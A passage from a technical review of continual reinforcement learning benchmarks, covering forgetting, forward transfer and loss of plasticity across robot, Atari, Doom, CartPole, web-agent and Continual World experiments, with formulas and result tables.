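Comparing GEM and A-GEM on track 1 also gives a rough idea of the noise, since they should differ there only by chance and by their chosen settings, such as the learning rate. Their final policies scored almost the same, 450 and 431, but Bagus and Gepperth also report scores for the whole training history, which were 3,144 for GEM and 5,569 for A-GEM. That gap of about 2,400 is larger than the gap of about 900 between GEM and replay on track 2 by the same measure.

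The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, and its plot of A-GEM training shows a run that the caption calls outstanding. Choosing the best settings for each method adds another bias. *Position* (Mesbahi, Panahi and Mastikhina, 2024) argues that tuning an agent over its whole lifetime is inappropriate for continual reinforcement learning, because it assumes unlimited access to the environment where the agent will later work. In the robot study, this bias may have favoured replay, which had more settings to choose from than the other methods.

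### Forgetting was not measured

Bagus and Gepperth tested each policy only on the track it had just finished. They never put the robot back on the straight line after training it on the slalom, so the scores do not measure forgetting directly.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had proposed a standard way to do this. After each sub-task, the researcher tests the network on all of them and records the results in a matrix, where R(i, j) is the score on sub-task j after training on sub-task i. For three tracks, the average change on the earlier ones is

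BWT = ½ · { [R(3,1) − R(1,1)] + [R(3,2) − R(2,2)] }

BWT stands for backward transfer, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. The racetrack study reports only R(1,1), R(2,2) and R(3,3), so two of the four numbers in the formula are missing.

The overlap between tracks provides some indirect evidence, since an agent that could no longer drive straight would do badly on the slalom. But the agent had 50,000 steps to relearn this before the test. The matrix works just as well with rewards as with classification accuracy, although Bagus and Gepperth considered the supervised measures inapplicable because a Q-network does not classify samples.

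The Track 2 results also count against the claim that the methods adapt well to new skills. Every method's average there is negative, and the best, GEM's, is −109. Bagus and Gepperth ran the baselines for ten times as long to check whether 50,000 steps were too few, but the paper gives no separate scores for those runs.

### Do the Q-values stay the same?

Bagus and Gepperth say their tracks contain no contradictions, meaning that the same observation has the same Q-values on every track. This is not strictly true, because a Q-value includes future rewards and the future differs between tracks.

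Suppose the line is perfectly centred. On track 1, the Q-value of driving straight is then 2, the maximum return. On track 2, the camera can deliver exactly the same images just before a left curve. If the curve pushes the line off centre and cuts the fourth and fifth rewards from 0.5 to 0.3, the Q-value is

2 − 0.2 × (0.75³ + 0.75⁴) ≈ 1.85

The effect is far larger for a robot that has only learned to drive straight. If it earns 0.5 three times and then loses the line, its return is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.281 − 0.422 ≈ 0.73, whereas the same policy used to earn 2.

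The change is limited to places near a curve, because with a discount factor of 0.75, a curve more than 20 cm away (ten steps at full speed) hardly matters. But the robot cannot tell these places from the rest of a straight stretch, so its network has to learn one average value for both.

The tracks can have different Q-values without being contradictory in the sense used here, which concerns the best action. Driving straight remains sensible on all three, though there may be small exceptions. On a straight line, a centred robot loses nothing by driving fast, but before a curve it cannot yet see, a slower speed gives it more images per centimetre and more time to react. A slight tendency to the left might also help on track 2, where every curve goes left, but not on track 3.

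GEM and A-GEM treat updates that conflict with stored examples as harmful, so even a small change in the Q-values matters. If the examples from track 1 still support a value near 2, the methods would hinder lowering it to 1.85, even though 1.85 is correct for track 2. This might have contributed to the poor scores on track 2, but the study has no measurements that could confirm it.

### The authors' limits and their later work

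Bagus and Gepperth call their setting restricted. The sub-task boundaries were known and sharp, whereas in reinforcement learning the data usually change gradually, at least from the learner's point of view. They expected that without clear boundaries, constraint-based methods such as GEM would be unusable or need a major redesign. They also expected real agents to face many more sub-tasks, as well as contradictions, which methods built to preserve old knowledge cannot handle.

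Members of the group have since addressed several of these points. *Informative Performance Measures for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the supervised measures of learning and forgetting to two simulated robot problems. It reports that a deep Q-network needs a large replay buffer to prevent forgetting but a small one to learn new things quickly. It also reports that later training sometimes improved the policies for earlier sub-tasks.

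*Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning* (Denker and Gepperth, 2025) includes two sub-tasks that directly contradict each other. A robot approaches coloured cubes, one colour per sub-task. In the first sub-task it should approach a red cube without touching it, and in the third it should push an identical cube. The table shows a deep Q-network's rewards on both sub-tasks after training on the third, for four buffer sizes.

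| Buffer size (steps) | Red cube, do not touch (best possible about 8) | Red cube, push (best possible about 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.35 | 17.11 |
| 5,000 | −1.20 | 17.33 |
| 15,000 | 2.99 | 12.91 |
| 50,000 | 8.93 | 8.70 |

The agent cannot tell the two cubes apart, so it treats them the same way. With a small buffer it pushes both, and with the largest it still follows the old rule. Both columns are needed to see this.

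Denker and Gepperth propose a different learner, adiabatic replay, which generates old samples from a frozen model instead of storing them. They conclude that it forgets much less, but their published figures cannot support this, because the table's 15 numbers for adiabatic replay are identical to those for the ordinary deep Q-network with the three smaller buffers. This looks like a copying error.

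*CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) includes a successor to the racetrack study, a benchmark of 150 line-following sub-tasks distinguished by the colours of the lines. The robot must also switch on the correct one of six lamps. The correct lamp depends on the colours and on how far the robot is along the track. Each sub-task uses four tracks and shares three of them with the next, and by the fifth sub-task none of the original four is left.

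This time Denker and Gepperth retested the first sub-task later in the sequence. A deep Q-network with replay initially scored 1.41 per step on it, out of a possible 2. Its score fell to 1.05 after ten sub-tasks, −0.21 after 70 and −0.54 after all 150, averaged over three runs. When the network learned sub-tasks individually, it scored between 1.41 and 1.49, so the decline came from the sequence and not from the difficulty of any one sub-task.

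Denker and Gepperth tested only standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the benchmark and left a comparison of continual learning methods to future work. They did not run GEM, A-GEM or NSR+. A-GEM has since done poorly on a sequence of robot-arm sub-tasks, as a later section describes.

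## How benchmark sequences are built

Bagus and Gepperth's tracks require mostly the same skills, whereas the tasks in the first sequences for deep reinforcement learning had much less in common. In those sequences, one agent learned several Atari games in turn. The games share a screen format and a set of 18 joystick actions.

### Atari games in sequence

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each game its own network, called a column. When the agent moves to a second game, the method freezes the first column and adds another with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from its own previous layer and from the previous layer of the frozen column. The agent can therefore use old features without changing them, so it cannot forget earlier games. However, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of columns, and the agent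 needs a task identity to select a column.

"Progressive Neural Networks" tested its method on two kinds of sequence. In one, the agent learned Pong and then an altered Pong, with the picture flipped, zoomed, recoloured or covered in noise. In the other, it learned Pong, River Raid or Seaquest and then one of 12 other randomly chosen games. The table shows the area under the learning curve on the second game, as a percentage of what a new network achieved on that game alone. A score of 100 means the first game made no difference.

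| Method | Pong variants, mean / median | Random games, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training the same network | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 |
| Two columns, the first trained on the earlier game | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 |

With Pong variants, learning the earlier game helped a lot. With randomly chosen games, the median gain was only about 12%, though a few much larger gains raised the mean. These results are averages over the best three of 25 runs, so they show how well each method can perform with settings that suit it.

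Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used a single network of fixed size and introduced elastic weight consolidation to protect it. After sub-task A, training on sub-task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, θ*_A,i is the value weight i had at the end of A, and F_i (the Fisher information) estimates how much that weight mattered for A. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 400 in the Atari experiments. With that value, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss if F_i is 0.01, but only 0.0002 if F_i is 0.0001, so training on B mainly changes the weights that mattered little for A.

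Each experiment used ten games chosen from 19 that a deep Q-network can play at human level. The agent played them in random order and returned to each one several times. Human-level play earned 1 point, the most any game could add, so the maximum total was 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never retained more than one game. With the penalty, the agent learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separate networks.

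The agent inferred which game it was playing from the screen. Giving it the true task identity improved its performance only modestly.

### Why unrelated games resemble disjoint classes

Each game in these sequences is easy to recognise because two random Atari games share no screens, just as two sub-tasks of split MNIST share no pictures. This lack of overlap is a weakness because, as Kessler and colleagues argued, it hides interference.

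The games also have few skills in common for an agent to reuse. Pong and Breakout both involve hitting a ball with a paddle, but the paddle moves vertically in one and horizontally in the other, and Rusu and colleagues write that some pairs of games have no discernible overlap. *COOM*, a later benchmark paper by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, calls the games "deeply unrelated". If an agent learns its second game no faster than its first, the score does not show whether the method is bad at reusing skills or there was nothing to reuse. A sequence of random games does test whether one network can hold several separate skills.

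### Returning to a game and failing to relearn it

Atari sequences have also been used to study loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a Rainbow agent, an improved deep Q-network, cycle through five or ten games, with 20 million frames on each before the next switch. The agent received no signal at a switch and kept its weights and replay buffer.

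In most games, Rainbow learned more slowly on each return and ended with a worse policy, and in some it eventually made no progress at all. Forgetting alone cannot explain this, because an agent that forgot everything between visits would still relearn each game to the same level every time. The network must also have lost some of its ability to learn.

In the game Alien, the Rainbow agent's weights changed only 20% as much on the tenth visit as on the first, although its prediction errors had grown. The figure was 75% for an agent that played Alien without interruption for the same number of frames. Inactive units may explain the smaller changes. Rainbow uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When a unit outputs 0, its incoming weights receive no correction, and by the end fewer than 1% of the units in the affected layers were active.

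The remedy was a different unit, the concatenated ReLU, which outputs two numbers:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

For an input of −2, a ReLU outputs 0 and a CReLU outputs (0, 2). One of CReLU's two outputs is always active unless the input is 0. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance each time it returned to a game. On single games, ReLU and CReLU did about equally well, so the gain came from preserving plasticity rather than from a generally better network. The agent still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

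Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder change by cycling through the built-in modes of a single game. In Breakout, the agent lost plasticity again. Three of the four modes with the steepest losses let the player catch or steer the ball, which changes the transitions. In Freeway, however, the agent recovered faster on each return and surpassed its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders only one mode got worse. Similarity between sub-tasks seems to matter, but they found it hard to judge in advance which modes are similar. They averaged only five runs, some of which took 50 days, and present the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen.

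Changing the activation function may not be enough to prevent loss of plasticity in general. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that in supervised tests, networks with ReLU or tanh units eventually did no better than a linear model, and that a smoother unit, ELU, reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't prevent it. The same paper introduces Slippery-Ant, a continual version of a standard task with a simulated four-legged robot, but warns that reinforcement learning adds many confounding factors and requires a search over tens of settings per algorithm. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses simulated bodies instead of games, with a single PPO agent controlling a half-cheetah, a hopper, a walker and an ant in a repeating order.

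### CRLMaze: one goal, changing appearance

In first-person 3D games, a researcher can change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, Lomonaco, Desai and colleagues built CRLMaze on ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The agent walks through a maze and gets a reward of 100 for picking up a column and −200 for touching a lantern. It can turn left, turn right or move forward.

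Each sequence has three maps and switches between them abruptly. The Light sequence changes the illumination, which affects how far the agent can see. The Texture sequence changes the walls, the Object sequence changes the shapes and colours of the columns and lanterns, and the All sequence combines the three. Wibowo and colleagues' classification would make these mostly initial-state shifts. The maze, the goal and the actions stay the same, so the sub-tasks require almost the same skill even though their images have very little in common.

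The table shows average rewards in the Object sequence for an agent that simply keeps training.

| After training on | Test on map 1 | Test on map 2 | Test on map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 930 | −974 | −1,005 |
| Map 2 | 962 | 1,045 | −988 |
| Map 3 | −758 | −214 | 1,013 |

After the first map, the agent can navigate the maze and collect columns, but it scores about −1,000 on maps where the maze and columns look different. A person would probably adjust within moments. By the end of the third map, the agent has lost both earlier skills.

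Lomonaco and colleagues summarise each table by averaging the six scores on and below the diagonal, which gives about 496 here. They compared ordinary training with three versions of elastic weight consolidation that differ only in when they apply the penalty. The averages over all four sequences were:

| When the method protects old weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 362 |
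| At fixed intervals | 361 |
| When recent rewards fall well below their longer-run average | 449 |
| When the researcher announces a new map | 503 |

Protection at the wrong moments gave no benefit on average, while a signal derived from the agent's own rewards recovered more than half of the benefit of a real announcement. The ranking varied between sequences, and fixed intervals scored best of the four when the light changed. The researchers tuned the settings for each method and sequence to maximise this score, which an agent in a changing world could not do. An agent trained on all three maps at once did better than every sequential method, so the network had enough capacity to learn all three.

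### COOM: changing appearance or changing goals

COOM, short for Continual Doom, uses the same engine but gives each of its eight scenarios its own objective, such as crossing a corridor full of pits, delivering weapons, pressing switches to hold up a falling ceiling, or hiding from monsters. The agent always has 12 actions, which combine moving forward or not, turning left, right or neither, and using or not using one extra command. That command is "attack" in some scenarios and "speed up" or "use" in others, so the same action can have different effects.

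The two main kinds of sequence are cross-domain and cross-objective. In a cross-domain sequence, every sub-task is the same shooting scenario with different wall textures, enemies, obstacles or viewing height. In a cross-objective sequence, each sub-task is a different scenario, and some of the goals conflict, such as approaching enemies in one scenario and running from them in another. But these sub-tasks don't strictly contradict each other, because the scenarios look different and the agent always knows which one it is in.

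Each sub-task lasts 200,000 steps. The agent has access to the task boundaries, and to the task identities during both training and testing. By default, the network has a separate output head for each sub-task, and the replay buffer is empty at the start of each sub-task. A success score of 0 corresponds to random play, and a score of 1 corresponds to a SAC agent trained to convergence on only the scenario being scored.

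Tomilin and colleagues compared eight ways of training on the eight-scenario sequences. PackNet, which freezes the most important weights after each sub-task and frees the rest, averaged 0.91 when only the appearance changed and 0.82 when the goals changed. Plain continued training scored 0.45 and 0.44, and A-GEM scored 0.30 on both. The similar scores across the two kinds of sequence suggest that a change in appearance alone is already hard for these agents. Elastic weight consolidation forgot almost nothing, but it learned new sub-tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

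The published formula for these averages covers all sub-tasks at all times, which cannot be right for the changing-goal sequence. An agent that scored zero on each sub-task before meeting it and mastered it immediately would average only 0.56 over eight sub-tasks. The scores presumably leave out sub-tasks the agent has not met yet.

Using one output head instead of eight, or extending the method's protection from the actor to the critic, changed performance a great deal. The table shows average performance on the sequence of eight goals for the default design and for each of these changes.

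| Method | Default | Single head | Critic protected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ClonEx-SAC (imitates its own stored behaviour) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| L2 (penalises all weight changes equally) | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| A-GEM | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Continued training | 0.44 | 0.13 | not tested |

The single-head network received the task identity as an extra input, so it could still tell the sub-tasks apart. It did worse because training on later sub-tasks changes the last layer, which earlier ones depend on. Using a separate head for each sub-task prevents this, but requires knowing the number of sub-tasks in advance.

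Protecting the critic probably hurts performance because a critic tied to the values of an earlier goal guides the actor poorly on the current one. An agent also does not need its old critics at test time. Tomilin and colleagues therefore let the critic adapt freely, and accept that it must relearn its values whenever an old sub-task returns.

The plasticity result on this benchmark also differed from the Atari result. A SAC agent that went through four of the goals ten times reached about the same peak every time. The two results are compatible because this experiment used a different algorithm and was much shorter. The whole run lasted 16 million frames (4 million steps of four frames each), fewer than Rainbow spent on one visit to one game.

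A harder version of the eight goals, with fewer platforms, tougher enemies and rarer rewards, remains largely unsolved. PackNet did best, with 0.20.

### The same pole seen through different numbers

An agent can also forget a skill for a while and then get it back. In November 2026, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, built a small benchmark to look for this. One of its two environments is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. In sub-task i, the agent does not see this list, s, but

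x_i = [T_i · s, e_i]

T_i is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the list without changing lengths or angles. The second part, e_i, is the task identity, written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Physics, rewards and actions are the same in every task, so the sequence is a pure observation shift.

For two numbers, one such matrix has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). It turns (0.2, 0.1) into (0.04, 0.22). Both pairs have the same length, and the original can be recovered exactly, but a network that learned to use the first number as the pole's angle now receives a mixture of both original numbers in its place.

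The design follows permuted MNIST, and reordering pixels is one kind of orthogonal transformation. In both benchmarks, each sub-task encodes the input differently but keeps the same correct answer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used permuted MNIST and examined which weights each sub-task relied on. When they shuffled most of the image, the sub-tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared those near the output, where the digits are the same. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, confirmed that elastic weight consolidation greatly reduces forgetting on permuted MNIST, though it slightly impairs learning of new sub-tasks.

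The task identity matters more in CartPole than in permuted MNIST. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a CartPole observation is an orthogonal transformation, and it makes a pole falling to the left look like one falling to the right. The same observation could therefore require opposite pushes in different sub-tasks. Adding the task identity to the input prevents this conflict because no two sub-tasks then share an input.

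The **stability gap** is a sharp drop in performance on earlier sub-tasks just after a new one begins, followed by partial or complete recovery. Other researchers had found it in supervised learning. To show that missing data are not the cause, Pusch and colleagues let the agent keep practising every sub-task it had met. Each sub-task had its own replay buffer, and every update drew equally from all of them. They tested performance every 15 steps after each sub-task boundary, over 50 runs per algorithm.

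All four algorithms, two tested on CartPole and two on a similar pendulum, showed the gap after at least one of the two boundaries. The gap persisted when the agent kept its old buffers and optimiser state, and when exploration restarted at the boundary.

The researchers then compared the path the weights take during training with straight lines from the network after sub-task 1 to the network after sub-task 2, and from there to the network after sub-task 3. They tested networks along these lines on sub-task 1. For the two SAC agents, performance along the lines stayed close to that of the endpoints, while performance during actual training dipped. A path without the dip therefore existed, but training did not follow it. For the deep Q-network, performance dropped sharply along the lines, so the choice of path explains less.

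The usual measures of forgetting compare scores at the ends of sub-tasks, so they can miss temporary forgetting. For example, they would not detect that a robot forgot how to balance for a few minutes if it recovered before the sub-task ended.

CartPole is much simpler than controlling a robot, and its creators offer the benchmark as a first check that takes little compute. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that agents adapt to new dynamics in CartPole too easily for it to be a meaningful test of continual learning.

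### Robots that lose and regain their legs

Their own benchmarks, published in April 2026, change the dynamics of two standard simulated robots: the HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner, and the four-legged Ant. Every million steps, the robot loses legs or gets them back, in this order: intact, no back, intact, no front, no back, intact, no front, intact. The Ant loses its legs in pairs. The intact body appears in four of the eight stages, so an agent that remembers earlier stages can often benefit.

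The main shift is in the transitions. On the HalfCheetah, the missing leg also disappears from the observations, and commands to its joints do nothing. The robot's goal of running east and its speed limit never change. The cost in the table counts violations of that limit. The agent is told when the body changes.

Forgetting here is the reward lost between leaving a sub-task and returning to it, as a fraction of the reward range. Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, combines PPO with elastic weight consolidation and subtracts five points of reward for each unit of cost. CPO is an existing method for learning under safety limits.

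| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO with experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | ran out of memory | | |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |

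Elastic weight consolidation did not reduce forgetting on the HalfCheetah. Replay had the lowest forgetting score there, but its agent barely learned to run, so it had little to forget. On the Ant, forgetting was low for most methods because they were still improving late in the sequence, and training with a damaged body improved performance with the intact one and vice versa. A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the reward.

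Safe EWC kept to the speed limit best but gave up some reward. CPO also kept violations low, but it forgot far more between visits. In a third benchmark, adapted from Continual World (described in the next section), a robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO tipped the mug more often just after the switch from the tap to the button, though the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided this but succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO.

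### Websites that change under a language-model agent

Environment shifts also affect language-model agents. Some web agents save successful procedures, called skills, to reuse later. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, October 2026) tests what happens to these skills when a website changes. It has 355 assignments with automatic checks, run on self-hosted copies of GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing).

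The goal, objects, available functions and success criterion stay fixed while the site changes in three ways. A contextual shift replaces the site with another version or theme, so menus and pages move. A perceptual shift alters the layout and the hidden labels that agents use to find buttons. An execution shift adds pop-up windows that block clicks. In the terms used for robots, the first two mostly change what the agent sees and where it starts, and the third changes the transitions, because the same click no longer has the same effect.

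Four methods learned their skills on the original sites and were then tested on the changed versions. Across the original and changed sites combined, the methods completed an average of 41% of assignments without added disturbances, 35% with perceptual shifts and 19% with pop-ups. One method, ASI, completed 54% on the original sites, 42% on the changed versions, and 16% on the changed versions with pop-ups.

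It is less clear that the skills caused the drop. ASI called a saved skill only 0.16 times per assignment on average, so it carried out most assignments without any. Much of the drop must come from the agent's general difficulty with changed pages. A companion method that checks which candidate actions are feasible on the current page, without changing the skills, raised ASI's average success from 38% to 41%. The largest gain, from 27% to 33%, came where pop-ups appeared on the original sites.

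SkillShift-Bench measures how well agents' skills still work after a site changes, but it is not a continual-learning sequence. The agents do not train on the changed sites and are not retested on the old ones, so the benchmark does not measure whether learning a new site would damage those skills.

### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | What shifts | Overlap between sub-tasks | What the agent knows | Main finding |
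|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Atari games (Rusu and colleagues) | Everything | Little or none | Boundaries and identities | Median gain from an earlier game about 12% |
| Random Atari games (Kirkpatrick and colleagues) | Everything | Little or none | Neither; it infers the game | One protected network can play several games |
| Cycling Atari games (Abbas and colleagues) | Everything, or the mode of one game | Little, or high for modes | Neither | Loss of plasticity; CReLU prevents it but not forgetting |
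| CRLMaze (Lomonaco and colleagues) | Appearance | Same skill, different images | Boundaries, for one method only | New looks alone cause forgetting |
| COOM, appearance (Tomilin and colleagues) | Appearance, enemies, obstacles | High | Both | Almost as hard as changing goals |
| COOM, goals (Tomilin and colleagues) | Rewards, transitions, appearance | Navigation | Both | Single heads and protected critics usually hurt |
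| Transformed CartPole (Pusch and colleagues) | Observation | Same skill, new encoding | Both | Stability gap despite full access to old sub-tasks |
| Damaged robots (Coursey and colleagues) | Transitions, partly observations | High; the intact body returns | Boundaries | No method combines high reward, safety and memory |
| SkillShift-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | Page structure, appearance, pop-ups | Same assignments | Does not apply; no training after the shift | Pop-ups do the most damage |

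## How much agents reuse from one sub-task to the next

An agent can remember everything it has learned and still take as long to learn its tenth sub-task as its first. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Continual World* that the field had focused on forgetting and neglected reuse. They built a benchmark from related sub-tasks to measure how much learning the earlier ones speeds up learning the later ones.

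### Three measures

Let p_i(t) be the agent's success rate on sub-task i after t total training steps. There are N sub-tasks of Δ steps each, so sub-task i ends at step i · Δ and the sequence ends at step T = N · Δ.

Average performance is the mean success rate over all sub-tasks, and researchers usually report its final value, P(T):

P(t) = (1/N) · Σ p_i(t)

Forgetting is the success rate that the agent loses between the end of a sub-task and the end of the sequence:

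F_i = p_i(i · Δ) − p_i(T)

Forward transfer compares two learning curves for the same sub-task. One comes from the agent that has been through the earlier sub-tasks, the other from a reference agent that starts with random weights:

FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^ref) / (1 − AUC_i^ref)

AUC (area under the curve) is here the average success rate over the Δ steps of training. The denominator is the gap between the reference agent's AUC and the highest possible AUC.

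For example, a reference agent might fail for the first 400,000 of a million steps, then improve linearly until it always succeeds from step 800,000 on. The area under its success curve is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. An experienced agent that improves linearly from step 200,000 and reaches 100% success at step 500,000 has an area of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The forward transfer is (0.65 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.42. If earlier training had instead delayed the rise to the last 400,000 steps, the area would be 0.2 and the transfer −0.33.

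The highest possible value is 1, but the lowest depends on the sub-task. An agent that never succeeds scores −0.67 in this example, −3 on an easy sub-task with a reference area of 0.75, and −0.25 on a hard one with a reference area of 0.2. Failure on an easy sub-task therefore lowers the average over sub-tasks much more than failure on a hard one.

Overlap between sub-tasks makes all three measures harder to interpret, because each treats sub-tasks as separate. In an average over the line-following robot's three tracks, driving straight counts three times. If the robot lost that skill on a fourth track and relearned it on a fifth, its forgetting score for the first track would be 0. A fast start on the slalom also doesn't show whether the straight track or the left curves helped. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) instead measures forward transfer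 only on a final sub-task that combines the earlier ones.

### Ten sub-tasks for a robot arm

Continual World uses ten sub-tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated problems for a robot arm. In order, the arm has to hammer, push a puck around a wall, close a tap, push an object back, pull an object with a stick, press a handle from the side, push a puck to a target, place an object on a shelf, close a window and unplug a peg. The main sequence, CW20, runs through all ten twice, with a million steps for each sub-task.

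In every sub-task, the observation has 12 numbers, which give the positions of the gripper, up to two objects and the goal. The action has four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Each sub-task has its own reward function for training, but the reported score counts only whether the object ends up close enough to its goal.

A shared format makes reuse possible, but the agent cannot tell from the 12 numbers which sub-task it is in. The same positions could require different movements in different sub-tasks, so the agent needs a task identity. Wołczyk and colleagues provide it by giving the networks a separate output head for each sub-task. They train the agent with SAC, and at each boundary between sub-tasks it empties its replay buffer and takes random actions for 10,000 steps.

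### The transfer matrix

To find out how much the sub-tasks could help one another, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on one sub-task and then on another, for all 100 ordered pairs. They used fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the same network with no protection against forgetting. The transfer matrix lists the forward transfer for each pair. Here is a small part of it:

| Learned first | Then push a puck | Then unplug a peg |
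|---|---|---|
| Close a tap | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Press a handle | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Push a puck | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Place on a shelf | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Unplug a peg | −0.28 | 0.74 |

Transfer depends on the order of the sub-tasks. Learning to push a puck first makes unplugging a peg much faster to learn, but learning to unplug a peg first makes pushing a puck slower to learn. Across all the pairs tested, average transfer varies about three times as much with the second sub-task as with the first, so what the agent is learning matters more than what it learned before.

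Repeating a sub-task immediately gave an average transfer of only 0.38. For pushing a puck, transfer was −0.01, meaning that the agent gained nothing from having just learned the same sub-task. This is mainly because of how the agent restarts. Keeping the old replay buffer raised the average to 0.58, and starting with the learned policy instead of random actions raised it to 0.61.

Wołczyk and colleagues used the matrix to estimate how much transfer a good method should achieve. For each sub-task after the first, they took the highest transfer from any single earlier one:

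RT = (1/N) · Σ max FT(j, i), where the maximum is over all j < i and the sum starts at i = 2

The best predecessor for unplugging a peg, the last of the ten sub-tasks, is pushing a puck, which contributes 0.81. The reference value over CW20 is 0.46. An agent could exceed it by combining knowledge from several sub-tasks, since the formula counts only one predecessor for each sub-task.

### How two methods protect old skills

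The importance estimate in elastic weight consolidation measures how strongly a small change in a weight would alter the policy. In Continual World the policy draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the importance of weight k for one state and one action number is

I_k = (change in μ per unit of weight / σ)² + 2 · (change in σ per unit of weight / σ)²

The method sums each weight's importance over the four action numbers and averages it over 2,560 states from the replay buffer. With σ = 0.1, a weight that shifts the mean by 0.5 per unit has an importance of 25, and one that shifts it by 0.01 has an importance of 0.01, so the penalty for moving the first is 2,500 times as strong.

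For a long sequence of sub-tasks, the method keeps the weights from the end of the latest sub-task and a running sum of importance values. The sum can only grow, so the weights gradually become harder to change.

After training on a sub-task, PackNet keeps the 5% of weights that matter most for it and retrains only those for 100,000 updates on data already collected. It then freezes them and releases the rest for later sub-tasks. The agent can still use the frozen weights but cannot change them, so by the twentieth sub-task only the last 5% of weights are left to train. PackNet needs the length of the sequence in advance and the task identity at test time to select the right weights.

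### What the 2021 benchmark found

The table gives results on CW20, averaged over 20 runs. The last column, the sum of final success and forgetting, is the average success rate just after training on each sub-task.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Success just after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Equal penalty on all weights (L2) | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
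| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 | 0.19 |
| Reference value | | | 0.46 | |

Fine-tuning learned each sub-task about as well as PackNet but retained little more than the last one (solving one sub-task in 20 gives a score of 0.05). Elastic weight consolidation forgot almost nothing but learned new sub-tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. Perfect Memory, which stores every step and replays from all of them, had a low forgetting score because it learned so little.

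No method came near the reference value of 0.46. PackNet reached a success rate of 0.80 on a sequence, higher than training on all ten sub-tasks at once, which reached 0.51, or 0.65 after rescaling the rewards.

Transfer fell on the second pass through the ten sub-tasks, which should have been easier. It dropped from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning, from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, and from about 0.02 to −0.39 for elastic weight consolidation. The fine-tuned agents had forgotten the sub-tasks by then, but agents trained with the other two methods could still perform them. The new output heads, the random exploration and the emptied buffer probably explain part of the drop. Wołczyk and colleagues also suspect loss of plasticity, which Abbas and colleagues found in Atari agents. PackNet also has only half its weights left to train when the second pass begins.

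Wołczyk and colleagues showed with shorter sequences that an unhelpful sub-task can interfere with reuse. They chose eight triplets A → B → C in which learning A alone helps with C far more than learning B does. An agent that remembers A well should still benefit from it on C, even after learning B.

| Training before C | Average forward transfer to C |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.57 |
| B only | 0.06 |
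| A then B, fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A then B, PackNet | 0.19 |
| A then B, elastic weight consolidation | 0.08 |
| A then B, Perfect Memory | −0.74 |

The method with no protection reused A best. PackNet remembered perfectly how to perform A, but that was not enough to make A useful for learning C.

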